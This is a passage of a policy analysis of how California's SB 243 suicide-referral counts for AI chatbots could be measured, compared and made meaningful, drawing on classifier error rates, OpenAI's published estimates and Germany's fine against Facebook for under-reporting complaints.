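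"Measuring" could also mean two things. Clinicians measure how serious one patient's suicidal thoughts are, usually with a standard set of questions, while public health researchers measure how common such thoughts are in a population. A chatbot could ask the clinician's questions after a user says something worrying, but that would do little for users whose messages are never flagged. Estimating how common suicidal thoughts are among all users requires a system to check every conversation, or a fair sample of them.

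The second kind of measurement depends heavily on definitions. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study by McBain and colleagues, who ran one classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21 percent concerned mental health if they counted only real people seeking help with a psychological problem, but 4.90 percent, about 23 times as many, if they counted any conversation with mental health content. These conversations cover mental health in general and come from users who chose to make them public, so neither figure estimates how many people are suicidal. But two operators could differ just as much in how they count fiction, dark jokes or questions about a friend, and both could cite research in support.

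McBain and colleagues also checked their classifier against 370 conversations that people had coded. It correctly identified 87 percent of the relevant conversations and excluded 95 percent of the rest. With those error rates, an operator in the earlier example would issue 541,000 referrals, 92 percent of them to people who had expressed no suicidal thoughts. A method with good published results can therefore still be unsuited to detecting something rare.

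Operators may prefer a looser reading of "evidence-based methods". In the section of its protocol on such methods, Anthropic says its approach draws on in-house expertise, outside partners, evidence-based frameworks and its experience of real use. That may describe careful work, but it includes no error rate that an outsider could check. Anthropic has also published a post with test scores for Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed clear risk. According to the post, a separate classifier triggers the crisis banner, but the post gives no error rate for that classifier.

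The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes a bill introduced that year that went slightly further than SB 243. It proposed that operators identify credible expressions of intent to harm through "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone". SB 243 doesn't rule out a plain keyword list, which might flag a student who says that homework makes them want to die and miss someone who hints at suicide without using a listed word. Contextual analysis can also miss signs of risk. One Ash user had agreed with the chatbot on a private code of shapes and colours, in which red meant being about to self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react.

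AB 1988 also proposed pausing the chatbot after a second such expression within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed it. Because each review would involve a human judgement on whether the system was right, an operator could use the reviews to calculate how often its repeat flags were false alarms. The reviews would not cover messages the system missed. Operators would have to send the Office of Suicide Prevention an additional yearly report on the pauses.

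The most defensible reading of "evidence-based" requires an operator to have compared its system's flags with clinicians' judgements of real conversations and to know roughly how often the system errs. Stamatis and colleagues showed that a company can do this. But no official has adopted that reading, and it is hard to see who would enforce it, since an injured user would more naturally sue over a missed referral than over the operator's methods or a false count.

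### What the Office of Suicide Prevention can do

The Office is a small public health unit with no regulatory role. The state created it in 2021. The California Department of Public Health asked for five positions and $780,235 a year to run it in that year's budget request, *Establishing the Office of Suicide Prevention*. The Office's *Year Two Highlights* (2023) gives its mission as addressing the root causes of suicide and self-harm through partnerships and similar work, and describes helping other agencies with training and statewide prevention efforts.

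The Office's founding law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, lists tasks such as assessing suicide prevention policies, monitoring and sharing data, convening experts and reporting on progress. The list doesn't include inspecting companies, and SB 243 didn't add that task. The Office also can't reject an incomplete report.

The California Department of Public Health's plans for the data are modest and fit these powers. In November 2025 it said that it would review what operators submit and use it for policy recommendations. It also expects the reports to help it track what guidance chatbots give about suicide prevention and how often. The reports should give it a rough idea of what the guidance is. But the count covers only referrals, and each operator chooses its own units, so a statewide total could mean very little.

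The Office could improve the data without new powers. SB 243 doesn't direct the Office to issue a reporting form, but it could publish a recommended one that asks operators to count one referral per conversation, count hotline numbers given in replies as referrals, and exclude users outside California. Companies could ignore the form, but many would probably use it, since a common method would protect them from unfair comparisons. The Office could also post the counts with a warning that a higher number doesn't mean a chatbot is more dangerous or safer.

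Newsom has since signed a bill that changes the Office's founding section; GovBuddy's *AB 1956* (2026) gives the date as 28 August 2026. LegiPlex summarises an earlier version, which would have required the Office to give special attention to boys and young men in its work with young people, and to report its progress to the legislature by July 2028. That would be a good time to tell legislators whether the counts are useful, since the first operator reports are due a year earlier.

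### OpenAI's voluntary estimates

OpenAI has already published more about suicidal conversations than SB 243 will require of it. Its most recent figures, from October 2026, measure how its models reply in tests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. These figures don't estimate how common such conversations are, how many real users need help, or how many of those users the system finds.

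OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, also from October 2026, bears more directly on the reminder rules than anything California will collect. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, less than 2 percent of teenagers use it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many of those chats would have ended anyway. The published figures also don't include the share of required reminders that appeared.

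On the day OpenAI released that report, Common Sense Media published tests of more than a dozen teen accounts. It found that ChatGPT did not reliably suggest a crisis hotline or professional help, and that alerts to parents came late or never. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. A referral count could not settle this dispute because it would omit conversations in which a teenager needed a referral to a hotline but didn't get one.

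In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week but gave no new estimate of suicidal conversations. The latest estimate is therefore still the one in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October 2025:

- In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
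- About 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

The two figures use different units and definitions, and converting one into the other would require knowing how many messages each user sends. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), published in August, multiplied the newer audience figure by the 0.15 percent to get more than 1.35 million people a week. That estimate is right only if the share has stayed the same since October 2025. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

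OpenAI also explained that such estimates are fragile because it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of rare conversations, and small changes in measurement can change the result a lot. For example, if the system wrongly flagged only 0.05 percent of users, and OpenAI did not correct for this, a third of the 0.15 percent would be false alarms. If the system also missed many people, the true share could be higher than 0.15 percent. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so readers can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

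Another of the October 2025 figures has a similar gap. OpenAI estimated that its updates had cut the rate of inadequate responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it gave no starting rate. A fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent and one from 1 percent to 0.35 percent are both 65 percent reductions, but the first would leave ten times as many inadequate responses.

Even so, readers could compare the estimate with OpenAI's referral count, assuming that SB 243 covers ChatGPT. If 15 million Californians use ChatGPT each week, 0.15 percent of them, or 22,500, would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That adds up to about 1.2 million weekly cases in a year. If OpenAI then reported 50,000 referrals in California for the year, it would mean that ChatGPT made referrals in at most about 4 percent of these cases, that OpenAI counted far fewer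 referrals than ChatGPT showed, or that the earlier estimate was much too high. Most companion apps have published no such estimate, so readers won't be able to check their counts even this roughly.

### When Facebook counted only some complaints

Germany has shown that a regulator can act on a misleading count. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to report every six months on the complaints they received about illegal content. In its first report, for the first half of 2018, Facebook disclosed 1,704 complaints. It had more than 32 million active users in Germany at the time (Clifford Chance, 2019), so it reported about one complaint for every 19,000 users.

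The number was low because Facebook reported complaints from only one of its two channels, the one it had set up specifically for the new law, as Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019) explains. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, out of a possible €5 million, for an incomplete report. The office said that counting only certain categories had created a skewed picture, according to Business Recorder. Facebook maintained that it had complied and that parts of the law "lacked clarity". It said it might appeal, DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reported.

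A chatbot operator could do much the same by counting its banners but not the hotline numbers in its chatbot's replies. Facebook's total was implausibly low for the size of its audience, and outsiders could spot very low referral counts in California in a similar way. The German case therefore supports publishing even crude numbers, because they can be enough to raise suspicion.

In Germany, suspicion led to a fine because officials had the power to impose one. In California, the Office of Suicide Prevention could only post a suspicious number, and a prosecutor would have to bring a case under another law. The operator would also have a good argument that it had counted correctly, because SB 243 doesn't define a notification. Facebook made a similar argument and was still fined, so the ambiguity may not protect an operator, but it would make prosecutors more hesitant to sue. A recommended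 form from the Office would weaken the operator's argument.

### The figures that would make a count readable

A few more numbers would make the referral count much easier to interpret. Collecting some of them would barely reduce users' privacy, but others would require someone to read users' conversations.

| Added figure | What it would show | Cost to users' privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Users and conversations in California | How large the operator is | Almost none |
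| Conversations flagged | How many flags led to no referral | Almost none |
| Different people referred | How far repeat referrals inflate the count | Small, except for tiny apps |
| Share of flagged conversations that reviewers confirm as suicidal | How many referrals are false alarms | Reviewers read messages from people in crisis |
| Share of unflagged conversations that reviewers find to be suicidal | How many people the system misses | Reviewers read many ordinary private conversations |

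An operator could take the total numbers of users, conversations and flags from its own systems. It might consider these totals commercially sensitive, but they reveal nothing about any individual. Counting how many different people were referred raises slightly more privacy concern, because the operator has to link referrals to accounts, and a count of one or two at a very small app might identify someone to their friends. Health agencies commonly withhold very small numbers to avoid identifying people, and the Office could do the same.

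The reviewed samples would distinguish Operator A from Operator B. If reviewers read 500 flagged conversations from each, they would confirm about 410 at Operator A and about 180 at Operator B, which would show that most of Operator B's referrals were false alarms. To estimate how many people each system missed, reviewers would also have to read conversations it hadn't flagged. In 10,000 of these from each operator, they could expect to find about 5 suicidal conversations at Operator A and about 30 at Operator B.

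Reading 10,000 private conversations to find 5 is hard to justify because it intrudes on the privacy of the other 9,995 users. Stamatis and colleagues reduced the number that people had to read by first screening 20,000 Ash conversations with a language model. Clinicians then read the 344 that the model had flagged and the app's own classifier had missed, along with the random sample of 600. In total, they found three conversations about self-harm in which the user received no crisis resources.

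The random sample served to check the screening model, because without it reviewers would not have seen a suicidal conversation that both automated systems missed. Only six of the 600 conversations contained suicidal or self-harm content. The model had flagged all six, but with so few cases its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 54 percent. If one conversation in 100 contains such content, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to find 100 cases. With 100 cases, they could estimate a detection rate of 90 percent to within about six points either way.

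Better tools could reduce the reading further. Anthropic has used Clio, an automated tool designed to find patterns in how people use Claude while protecting their privacy, to study emotional conversations. An operator could use a similar tool to estimate how often suicidal thoughts come up. People would still have to read some of the conversations to check the tool's labels, because otherwise the operator would be relying on one automated system to measure another.

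Operators could ask users for permission to include their conversations in such a sample, but people who talk about suicide may be less likely to agree, and the sample would then understate the problem. A better compromise might be to have independent clinicians read the conversations on the operator's own systems, with names and identifying details removed, and publish only the rates. Their results would also be more credible than Slingshot AI's audit, which came from the company itself.

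The added figures could be reported without users' names, so they would comply with SB 243's ban on personal information in the reports. But they are not on the short list of items the reports may contain, so the legislature would have to amend Section 22603 before the Office could collect them. An operator confident in its detection system could still publish them alongside its first count.
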